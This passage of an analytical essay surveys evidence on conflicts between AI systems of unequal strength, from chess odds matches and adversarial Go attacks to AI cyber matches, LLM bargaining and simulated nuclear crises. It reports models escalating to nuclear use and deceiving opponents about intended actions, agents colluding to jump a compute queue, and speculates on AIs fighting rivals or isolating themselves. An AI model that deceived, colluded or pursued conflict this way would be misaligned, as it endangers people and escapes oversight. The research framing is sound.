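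Draws are common between top chess programs. In a 2020 championship final with shuffled starting positions, Stockfish won 8 games against Leela Chess Zero, drew 42 and lost none, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Stockfish's score of 58 percent corresponds to a lead of about 56 Elo rating points. A 2026 final ended 59–41, according to a forum post quoted by Blass (2026) in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*.

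Being able to draw most games protects a weaker side less if its opponent can keep trying. A player that loses 16 percent of its games and draws the rest has an even chance of getting through four games without a loss, but only a 3 percent chance of getting through 20.

### How much material skill can replace

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine with versions that start the game without some of their pieces. These versions have played many strong humans, including grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess.

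| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Speed | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Drew the match |
| Queen, in return for an enemy knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | Lost 20–14 |
| Rook | Club players and masters in Jerusalem | Classical | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

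Nakamura's results come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who provides the hardware for these versions of Leela and tunes their settings. Xiong's match was part of a public challenge with a $300 prize, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Titled players played more than 400 games at the slower allowed speed, and only Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, outscored Leela.

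Humans do much better against a handicapped chess engine when they have more time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers 31 games in which people had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed without one of its rooks. Leela scored 71 percent against players with an average rating of 2166, a performance rating of 2321. In blitz with the same handicap, its performance rating was 2909 against grandmasters from the world's top 50, almost 600 points higher.

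A less skilled AI with more hardware would likewise prefer a conflict that left it time to check each decision. This is consistent with the earlier result that a long war favors the stronger side, because that result came from adding more battles rather than giving each player more time for each move.

Figures in the Jerusalem report also suggest how much skill a material advantage can offset. The report puts the value of a missing rook at about four pawns at the start of the game and a missing knight at about three. In classical chess, it predicts an even match between Leela and a player rated 2400 if Leela gives up a rook, or a player rated 2600 if it gives up a knight. One extra pawn would therefore offset about 200 rating points, enough to turn an even match into a 76–24 one.

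The estimate for the knight is uncertain. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster rated 2473, led an earlier version of Leela 4–3 with one classical game to play, according to a post quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

Training for a particular disadvantage can help a chess engine as much as extra pieces. In March 2024, Leela played David Navara without a knight, using an ordinary network, and scored 3 points out of 10. In December, with a network trained for such handicaps, it scored 9.5 out of 14 against Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) credits the new network with a tremendous improvement. The difference between the two scores corresponds to about 280 rating points, although 24 games against two people are too few for a precise estimate. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network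 for odds games* (2024) reports that the specialized network also won 14 of 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and lost 2. An AI with less hardware than its rival might gain in the same way by training for that situation.

These matches are limited evidence about contests between two AIs, because skill makes up for much less missing material when the gap in skill is small. A player missing a rook loses against perfect play, so Leela can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. In Jerusalem, nobody beat it with less than 97 percent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with 90 to 92 percent. An AI only slightly weaker than Leela would make far fewer mistakes than these players and would probably keep the advantage of an extra rook.

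The people who did win simplified the game into endings they knew how to win. An AI with better hardware but less skill could try something similar by cutting its outside connections and running fewer kinds of software, which would leave its rival fewer mistakes to exploit.

### Weak players that beat a superhuman one

Like the contest functions, Elo ratings cannot represent a circle in which each player beats the next. The board game Go provides an example. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Their programs won more than 97 percent of the games by luring KataGo into serious blunders.

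The attacking program beats KataGo but otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. A 97 percent score would put the attacker about 600 Elo points above KataGo and the amateurs higher still, even though KataGo beats amateurs. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was training KataGo on examples of the attack, which its developer had already started doing. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for new ways to beat KataGo, and KataGo learned to stop them. The third was training another Go program with a different kind of network. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

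| Defense | Attacker's win rate, defender searching a little | Attacker's win rate, defender searching a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | 91% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 81% | 42% |
| Different kind of network | Not reported | 78% |

"A little" means 512 steps of search per move, which is enough to make KataGo superhuman, and "a lot" means 65,536. In the first two rows, the two columns show results from different attackers. In the first row, they also show results against different versions of KataGo.

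KataGo did stop losing to the original attacker after training on examples of its attack, and new attacks took more computing power to find. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. Extra search could also help. The attacker that won 81 percent of its games won only 4 percent when the defender searched eight times as much, though that attacker had needed less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the program it beat. The tests end with the May 2024 version of KataGo, so they don't show whether later versions are safer.

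A weaker AI, B, might know of such a flaw in a stronger one, A. Suppose A would normally have a 97 percent chance of beating B, but there is a 10 percent chance that B has found a flaw that would let it win 90 percent of the time. A's overall chance of winning is then 88 percent. If war destroys 20 of 100 units, the least A should accept in a settlement falls from about 78 units to 71. B might gain those 7 units even if it hadn't found a flaw, as long as A couldn't rule out that it had.

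The attackers in these experiments practiced against a frozen copy of the target program, with no limit on the number of games. A real rival might not have that advantage. B could do the same if it had stolen A's weights or A's developer had published them. If A kept its weights secret and changed often, B would have to find the weakness with much less practice. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update while an attacker is still learning, but did not test any.

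### Attack-and-defense matches

Some security competitions come closer to what two hostile AIs might do. Each team gets an identical computer with flawed software and has to protect it while trying to break into the other team's. Teams earn points for keeping their own services running and for capturing "flags", hidden pieces of text that prove a break-in.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 of these matches between AI teams, each lasting 15 minutes, and 12 were draws. Most often, neither team captured a flag and both kept everything running. Because both teams used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, the matches don't measure how often a better team wins.

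In 8 of the 11 decisive matches, neither team captured a flag, and the losing team lost because it kept its own services running less well. The AI defenders often damaged settings that had nothing wrong with them. Of the 46 teams, 54 percent repaired at least one flaw, but only 24 percent did so while keeping everything running. That was slightly fewer than the 28 percent that broke into the other machine. People sometimes had to redirect the agents.

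Although the two teams were nominally equal, one side won 9 of the 11 decisive matches. A fair coin would produce a result at least that lopsided about 7 percent of the time. The result could be luck, or the setup could have favored that side, since the teams did not alternate positions.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) later pitted different models against each other in 20-minute matches on ten machines. One of the models, alias1, came from the researchers' own company, Alias Robotics.

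| Opponent | alias1 won | Tied | alias1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Neither result is strong evidence of which model is better. Alias1 led Claude Sonnet 4 by only one machine, with a 3–2 split of the decisive results. Against GPT-5, Alias1 lost twice as many machines as it won, even though it had scored higher than GPT-5 on the two main sets of challenges without an opponent, solving 67 percent against 58 and 31 percent against 28.

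The company has an interest in these numbers, and that interest is evident in another comparison. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report that their own agent, running alias1, scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best AI agent. They used only two machines, both rated very easy, and alias1 had beaten GPT-5 on the same two. They also counted their agent's best scores from four matches, but each rival's scores from only one.

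A team's organization can also matter. *Cybersecurity AI*, a follow-up by the same company (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), reports results for the two easy machines. On one machine, a team whose attacker and defender shared one map of the situation won 55 percent of its matches and lost 15 percent against a team that guided the two separately. On the other, the sharing team won 52 percent and lost 29 percent against an unguided team.

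A university competition in which teams worked on challenges side by side gives a better idea of how much the model matters. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran 12 combinations of agent software and Claude models on the same 17 new challenges that human teams faced. The best combination would have placed second overall, at a cost of about $96. With weaker models, all the agent software did about equally badly. Nobody was attacking the agents, so the result measures their skill at breaking into systems but not their ability to withstand attacks.

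Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. The share of draws could rise or fall with these newer models, because they might finish break-ins that the older models could not complete in 15 or 20 minutes, but would also make fewer blunders when defending.

### Tournaments between programs that AIs write

The largest set of matches between different models comes from programming. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had eight models write programs that competed in six games, including poker and simulated tank combat. Each tournament had 15 rounds, and before each round the models could study records of earlier rounds and rewrite their programs. There were 1,680 tournaments, so luck affects the results much less than in the security matches.

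The better model usually won. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rating, 1389, and Qwen3 Coder the lowest, 952. This 437-point gap means the top model should win about 93 percent of tournaments against the bottom one.

The ranking depends heavily on the game, though. The table applies the Elo formula to the published ratings of the two best models.

| Game | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude's expected score |
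|---|---|---|---|
| Core War | 1641 | 1199 | 93% |
| BattleSnake | 1470 | 1339 | 68% |
| RobotRumble | 1423 | 1293 | 68% |
| RoboCode | 1361 | 1409 | 43% |
| Halite | 1408 | 1522 | 34% |
| Poker | 1248 | 1599 | 12% |
| Overall | 1389 | 1360 | 54% |

Two AI systems could have nearly equal overall ratings even if one were a strong favorite in Core War and the other in poker. If two AIs could fight in several ways, a small gap in their overall ratings would be a poor predictor of the winner, and the outcome would depend heavily on which of them chose the kind of fight.

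The leader also dominates less when there are more players. In two-player Core War, the winner changed from one round to the next 18 percent of the time. With six players, it changed 48 percent of the time, and tournament winners took 29 percent of the points, compared with 78 percent with two players.

In another experiment, three models could read their opponent's code from the previous round, but this helped less than one might expect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read it in 99 percent of rounds and did slightly worse than before, while GPT-5 read it in only 13 percent and did better. Agreements that depend on reading another AI's program would need models that learn much more from what they read.

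Yang and colleagues conclude that models adapt badly after a defeat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 percent of all rounds, but less than a third of those after a loss. Part of this drop would happen even if the models adapted well. Suppose a model wins 95 percent of its rounds against weak opponents and 45 percent against strong ones, and meets both equally often. It wins 70 percent overall, but only 49 percent after a loss, because the opponent that beat it is probably strong. The actual drop was larger, and the models often changed their programs without testing them, so poor adaptation probably explains some of it.

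The best models of 2025 were also far below the top level of play. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not win any rounds against a program written by a human expert. One AI can seem much stronger than another even when both are weak at the game.

### What the rules prevent

Every match described here had rules that both sides had to accept. In chess, Leela could not threaten to shut down its opponent's computer to get its rook back. In the 23 security matches, the agents had instructions not to overwhelm a machine with traffic or destroy it, which are the options that would give a losing AI the most leverage.

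The rules also protect the weaker side. A defender that holds out for 15 minutes gets a draw, whereas an attacker in a real conflict could return the next day with a better plan. The security matches gave both teams identical machines, so neither could win by bringing more hardware, but the weaker team also could not retreat to machines that its rival had never seen. CodeClash let the models improve between rounds but limited each to the same amount of work, so an early winner couldn't use its gains to pull further ahead.

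A draw in a match also differs from a draw in a war. When both security teams finished with full points for their services and had captured no flags, neither had lost anything, so the result was closer to peace than to a stalemate. Two AIs at war could fail to defeat each other and still use up much of what they were fighting over. They could also stop fighting and divide what was left, an option none of these competitions offered.

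## Experiments in which AI systems bargain or decide on war

Researchers have also had language models bargain over prices and play national leaders in a crisis. In the bargaining experiments, neither side can attack, and a failed negotiation just leaves both without a deal. The crisis experiments include war but no settlement that both sides could rely on.

### Unequal models from the same family

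In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. One model plays a seller that makes a product for $30 a unit, and the other plays a buyer that resells it for $60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they don't agree. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high, at around 80 units, or low, at around 40. With the best choices, they can expect to earn a combined total of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low.

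Both models' instructions also include how much each side loses by waiting. At a patience of 0.9, a dollar of profit is worth 90 cents if it comes one round later.

In one part of the experiment, GPT-5.2 negotiated 480 times with the less capable GPT-5-mini, half of them as the seller. The table shows the seller's share of the profit, both in these negotiations and when each model faced a copy of itself.

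| Seller | Buyer: GPT-5.2 | Buyer: GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62% | 65% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48% | 58% |

GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini in both roles. When they negotiated with each other, GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 as the seller, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 in that role. Liang and Xu attribute the difference to GPT-5.2 holding out longer, since negotiations lasted an average of 2.46 rounds when it was selling and 2.03 when GPT-5-mini was. At a patience of 0.9, the extra wait costs a seller about 4 percent of its profit, far less than the 37 percent that GPT-5.2 gained. But no one tested whether GPT-5.2 would lose its advantage if it had to settle sooner, so other skills may explain part of it.

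Patience affected the split more than capability did. In these pairings, buyers got about 67 percent of the profit when only the seller was in a hurry, and 26 percent when only the buyer was. Swapping the two models' roles changed the split by only 17 points. A capable AI that needed a quick deal could therefore get worse terms than a less capable one that could wait.

Bargaining skill would also matter less than the odds of winning a war. Averaged over both roles, GPT-5.2 took about 59 percent of the profit against GPT-5-mini. In the earlier example, A has a 90 percent chance of winning a war, and peace saves 20 units. If A took 59 percent of that saving, it would end up with about 84 units, compared with 82 with an equal split. Raising A's chance of winning to 99 percent would add about 7 units.

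Weak models sometimes accept deals that lose them money. All the models had instructions to refuse such deals, but in negotiations between copies of the same model, one side took a loss 19 percent of the time with the least capable models and never with the most capable ones. A weak AI might similarly accept a settlement that was worse for it than fighting.

### Stronger and weaker Claude agents in a marketplace

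Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how AI agents of unequal strength trade people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent then traded on each person's behalf with a budget of $100, without asking for approval. In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the less powerful Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

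For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price, and neither is likely to be due to chance. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals. Because the agents chose whom to trade with, Anthropic warns that the price differences may be overestimated if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

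People with Haiku agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Haiku's deals an average of 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

If a weaker AI were equally unaware of its poor terms, unequal bargaining might lead to a lopsided peace rather than war. But the survey questioned the people, not their agents. The people exchanged their belongings only after one of the all-Opus runs, so the deals between unequal models were simulated.

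### The seller's model and the buyer's

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which nine models haggled over electronic devices, vehicles and homes. The two roles were far from equal, because the seller knew the wholesale cost while the buyer knew only the retail price and its own budget.

The average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points across selling models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buying models when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

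The difference between the roles was smaller in other experiments. In Anthropic's marketplace, Opus's advantage was nearly the same in both roles. In Liang and Xu's table, replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 raises the seller's share by an average of about 11 points and the buyer's by 7. Private information can't fully explain why the seller's model matters more, because the buyer had the private information in that experiment. Two AIs dividing computing power would have no obvious buyer or seller, so the finding more likely to carry over to them is that the better model gets better terms in either role.

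Larger models also got better prices when Zhu and colleagues compared six versions of Qwen2.5, which had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights. This was true for both buyers and sellers, whether the versions bargained with one another or with DeepSeek-R1.

A model that gets good prices may close fewer deals. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest haggler overall but completed fewer sales than average. GPT-4.1 balanced price and sales better and earned the highest total profit of any seller, 13.3 times GPT-3.5's. In this experiment, the only consequence of a failed negotiation is a lost sale. If two AIs could fight when they failed to agree, the toughest bargainer might end up in more wars.

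### Flagship models from different providers

Liang and Xu also ran 1,440 negotiations between the three providers' flagship models. The table shows the buyer's share of the profit, including when each model faced a copy of itself.

| Seller | Buyer: GPT-5.2 | Buyer: Gemini-3-Pro | Buyer: Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

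Averaged over both roles, Gemini took 56 percent of the profit against GPT-5.2 and 59 percent against Qwen, and GPT-5.2 took 54 percent against Qwen. Qwen's main weakness was selling, where it gave most of the profit to every buyer. Two copies of Qwen bargaining with each other reached almost 99 percent of the possible joint profit, slightly more than two copies of GPT-5.2, so Qwen's skill at finding efficient deals would not have predicted how poorly it claimed its share.

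Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider can matter more than its capability in deciding who gains. The comparison is a limited test of that claim, because all three models were flagships. It doesn't show whether a much weaker model from one provider could bargain as well as another provider's best. Zhu and colleagues did pair models of very different ability from different providers, and the more capable ones generally got better deals.

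### Models that overlook their own leverage

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) examined bargaining between two copies of the same model in unequal positions. The copies negotiated the price of a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The instructions made one side either strong, with a good alternative and little time pressure, or weak, with a poor alternative and a lot of time pressure. The table gives the median price when the models also had details about the house and its neighborhood.

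| Model | Strong seller | Weak buyer | Weak seller | Strong buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $233,800 | $232,500 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $233,800 | $235,000 | $235,000 |

Models that used their leverage would have settled on higher prices in the first two columns than in the last two. Two of the models settled on the same price every time, and o4-mini sold the house for more as a weak seller than as a strong one. People given the same task with no difference in power usually settled at about $230,000, halfway between the limits.

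Shah and colleagues report that better models do not negotiate better. They tested four small OpenAI models, each against itself, so the experiment can't show whether one of them would get better terms from another.

More recent models do respond to leverage when the instructions state it as a number. In Liang and Xu's negotiations between identical models, the buyer should in theory get about 13 percent of the profit when only the buyer is in a hurry and 91 percent when only the seller is. Buyers actually averaged 40 and 71 percent, a shift of 31 points instead of 78. People in the laboratory experiments also stayed too close to even splits, and AIs with the same habit could likewise end up fighting more when one is much stronger.

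Knowing the other side's limits can also give an agent leverage. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the risk that an agent will use this knowledge to set its offers and take as much as possible. In another of the paper's simulations, agents compete for a limited supply of cheap computing time, and two of them can end up moving each other forward in the queue while delaying the rest. Instructions to behave fairly often failed to prevent such behavior when the simulation's rules did not enforce them.

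### The chance of victory as a reason to invade

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to act as the leader of a major power and rate from 0 to 100 its willingness to order an invasion. The experiment used five situations, including a preemptive war and an attack on a breakaway island. Each had 128 versions that varied seven features, such as the chance of victory and the expected deaths. Chupilkin ran each of the 640 versions 100 times.

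The average score was 35. It was 23 points higher when the chance of quick victory was at least 70 percent than when it was at most 30 percent. High domestic support raised it by 26 points. Heavy military or civilian casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by 6 to 9 points. Better odds of victory added 31 points when domestic support was high and 15 when it was low.

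Chupilkin calls the results remarkably consistent across models, but four other models, which rated only a war over a sphere of influence, differed greatly.

| Model | Average score | Effect of a high chance of victory | Effect of a closing window of opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 | +25 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | +2 | +2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.0 | 27 | +4 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39 | −8 | +19 |
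| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 | +9 | +2 |

GPT-4o almost never favored invading, whatever the odds of victory. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was less willing to invade when victory was more likely, which suggests that it may have misunderstood the task. Claude also reacted strongly to a closing window of opportunity, the motive behind preventive war.

Even GPT-4o-mini's answers don't show that it would attack a weaker country instead of settling with it. The model was asked about invasion without being given the terms of any settlement, so its higher scores may mean only that it rated war as a better idea when war was likely to succeed.

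### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. Every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents.

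At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games, and at least one side threatened much larger strategic nuclear attacks in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks.

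Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting line, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The design of the game may also have discouraged concessions, since every game ended with a winner and conceding did not guarantee peace.

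Deception varied by model and level of escalation. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation. At middle levels, it went further than announced 70 percent of the time, and its opponents did not adjust. Gemini did what it had announced only about half the time overall.

Payne also describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint in a surprise attack on Gemini. One turn before the attack, GPT-5.2 announced a sharp escalation but took a much milder action. On the last turn, it announced a nuclear campaign and chose to carry it out, and an accident then turned the campaign into all-out war. Gemini had expected a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had often failed to carry out its threats. The episode is weak evidence of planned deception because GPT-5.2's final announcement was honest, but it does show how a history of empty threats can make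 a real one hard to recognize.

### Relative strength in the crises

In the simulation, one country had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had nuclear superiority, by 57 percent to 43, but lost every game against the other two models. Payne concludes that superior weapons don't help a side if its rival doesn't expect it to use them.

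The results changed when the game had a deadline. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 also became far more aggressive when there was a deadline. The highest level it reached in a typical game rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not fully explain the increase. The claim about nuclear superiority is based on four losses by a side with a fairly small advantage, which is too little evidence to show that strength doesn't matter.

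The models gave both strength and weakness as reasons to escalate. In one game, Claude wrote that its "superior nuclear arsenal" gave it an advantage if the crisis kept escalating. In another, it escalated because its military and territorial position was "catastrophic". In the scenarios about a rising and a declining power, models argued for acting before the balance shifted, as the theory of preventive war predicts. But the prompt for the rising power included the idea that its opportunity might not come again, so the argument was not entirely the models' own.

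Other models have also escalated in war games. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes two earlier sets of games. In the first, from 2024, all five models escalated, although peaceful actions were more common than aggressive ones. In the second, from 2025, 12 newer models showed similar tendencies, and stronger reasoning did not remove them. Payne also cites an experiment in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

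### Better terms, escalation and attacks from strength

None of these experiments shows that a more capable AI will attack a weaker one because it is stronger. More capable models tend to get better terms, especially from weaker models in the same family, but in those experiments they had no way to attack. In simulated crises, models escalate when they are losing as well as when they are ahead. They don't always escalate, though. When GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling, such as putting its forces on alert.

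GPT-4o-mini's greater willingness to invade when victory was likely is the closest result to a stronger AI attacking because of its strength. A better test would give the stronger side a binding offer that reflected its strength. Suppose two copies of the same model compete for 100 units, and war would destroy 20 and leave the rest to the winner. If A has an even chance of winning, B offers it 50 units, and if A has a 90 percent chance, B offers it 82. Both offers are worth 10 units more to A than war. If A attacked more often in the second case, its strength would be making it more aggressive even though war was no better relative to the offer. Researchers could then replace A with a more capable model to see whether skill also made attacks more likely.

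### Role-play, prompts and missing stakes

The models in the crisis experiments were playing characters. Payne's instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini often wrote about using its reputation for unpredictability as a weapon. Claude wrote similarly when it played that leader against a copy of itself. Some of what looks like a model's own strategy may therefore come from the role it was assigned. Role-play also affected Anthropic's marketplace, where one agent said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home.

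Some changes to the instructions affect bargaining much more than others. When Liang and Xu limited two copies of GPT-5-mini to numerical offers, with no conversation, the buyer's share rose from 42 to 51 percent. In Anthropic's marketplace, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once the researchers accounted for sellers' asking prices. A model's behavior under one set of instructions is therefore a poor guide to its behavior under another, and an AI acting on its own goals might have no such instructions.

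Training may also have made some models more restrained than a future AI would be. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 avoided escalation because people had rewarded it for harmless answers during training, but can't confirm this without access to the training details. Even when GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons, it tried to limit the strikes to military targets.

The models in these experiments had nothing of their own to lose. A model that started a simulated nuclear war could at most lose the game, and an agent that overpaid for a bicycle was spending someone else's money. Payne suggests that human leaders have avoided nuclear war partly out of fear, a fear that models may lack. An AI that could lose its own hardware might be more careful than these models, or it might be quicker to attack a rival that threatened it.

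## Observations of deployed AI systems

AI systems already in use show how large the gaps between rival developers' models are and how agents treat one another in unplanned encounters, whereas experiments place AI systems in designed conflicts.

### How long a lead lasts

The research organization Epoch AI has tracked which model held the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index since March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, including Claude 3 Opus. Each held it for less than 100 days, with a median of about seven weeks.

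A company can stay ahead longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for at least 194 days in a row.

A new model can take first place without being clearly stronger than the old one. GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, also from OpenAI, which scored 150.5 against 150.0. The range of plausible scores for each model is at least 9 points wide. Models from rival companies can be almost as close. In figures that Epoch AI published in 2026, the best public models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored 159, 157, 156 and 155, again with overlapping ranges. Two AIs this close might not know which was stronger, and if each thought it was ahead, they could find it hard to agree on how to divide what they both want.

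These scores cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company with a better unreleased model could have a longer lead than outsiders realize.

### How far followers trail

A larger gap separates the leaders from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. It measured the lag for each day by finding the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag grows to six months if the open model has to score higher than the earlier leader, rather than statistically match it.

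The real gap may be wider. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a newer count that uses a different index, put the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind on December 3. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. On this measure, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so each figure depends partly on the date of the count.

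Chinese developers, who make most of the best open models, may fall further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the United States has made it harder for them to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and that American companies have strengthened their defenses against distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. It suggests the lag could reach nine months. Hanson expected followers to keep up by copying, so a leader that can prevent copying should keep its lead longer.

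For a conflict between AIs, the lag in hacking skills probably matters more than the lag in general ability. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put two leading open models four to seven months behind leading closed models in these skills, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The better of the two, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, but only one from almost seven months earlier on long attacks. AISI treats the result for long attacks as weaker evidence because it ran fewer long tests.

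Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for a newer model, GLM-5.3. His method differs from AISI's, so the two results don't show that the gap has widened again.

A general index can hide a large gap in offensive cyber skills. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind at its release by Raschka's count. But The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when British and American government institutes tested it on offensive cyber tasks.

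### What a four-month lag is worth

The earlier formula uses a doubling time to convert a lag into a ratio of strengths. One source of doubling times is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that since late 2024, time horizons have doubled every 4.2 months for software tasks and every 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 5.7 months for attacks, based on a study by the firm Lyptus Research that used 291 tasks and ten security experts. The table shows what a four-month lag would mean if strength doubled as fast as time horizons.

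| Source of the doubling time | Doubling time | Leader's strength relative to its rival's | Leader's chance of winning (*m* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks | 4.2 months | 1.9 times | 79% |
| Cyber tasks, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 1.8 times | 76% |
| Cyber tasks, Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 1.6 times | 73% |
| Cyber tasks, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 1.4 times | 67% |

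AISI made the estimates in the second and fourth rows three months apart. If war would destroy 20 of 100 units, that revision alone raises the minimum the leader should accept from 53 units to 61. Newer models have since exceeded even the faster trend, and AISI doesn't know whether this is a one-time jump or the start of a new trend.

### Why a test score does not measure power

Doubling an AI's time horizon does not make it twice as strong in a conflict. One of AISI's tests requires a model to break through a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. If disabling a rival required all 32 steps, an AI that could complete 20 would fail just as one that could complete 10 would, but a small improvement that got an AI through the last step could decide the conflict.

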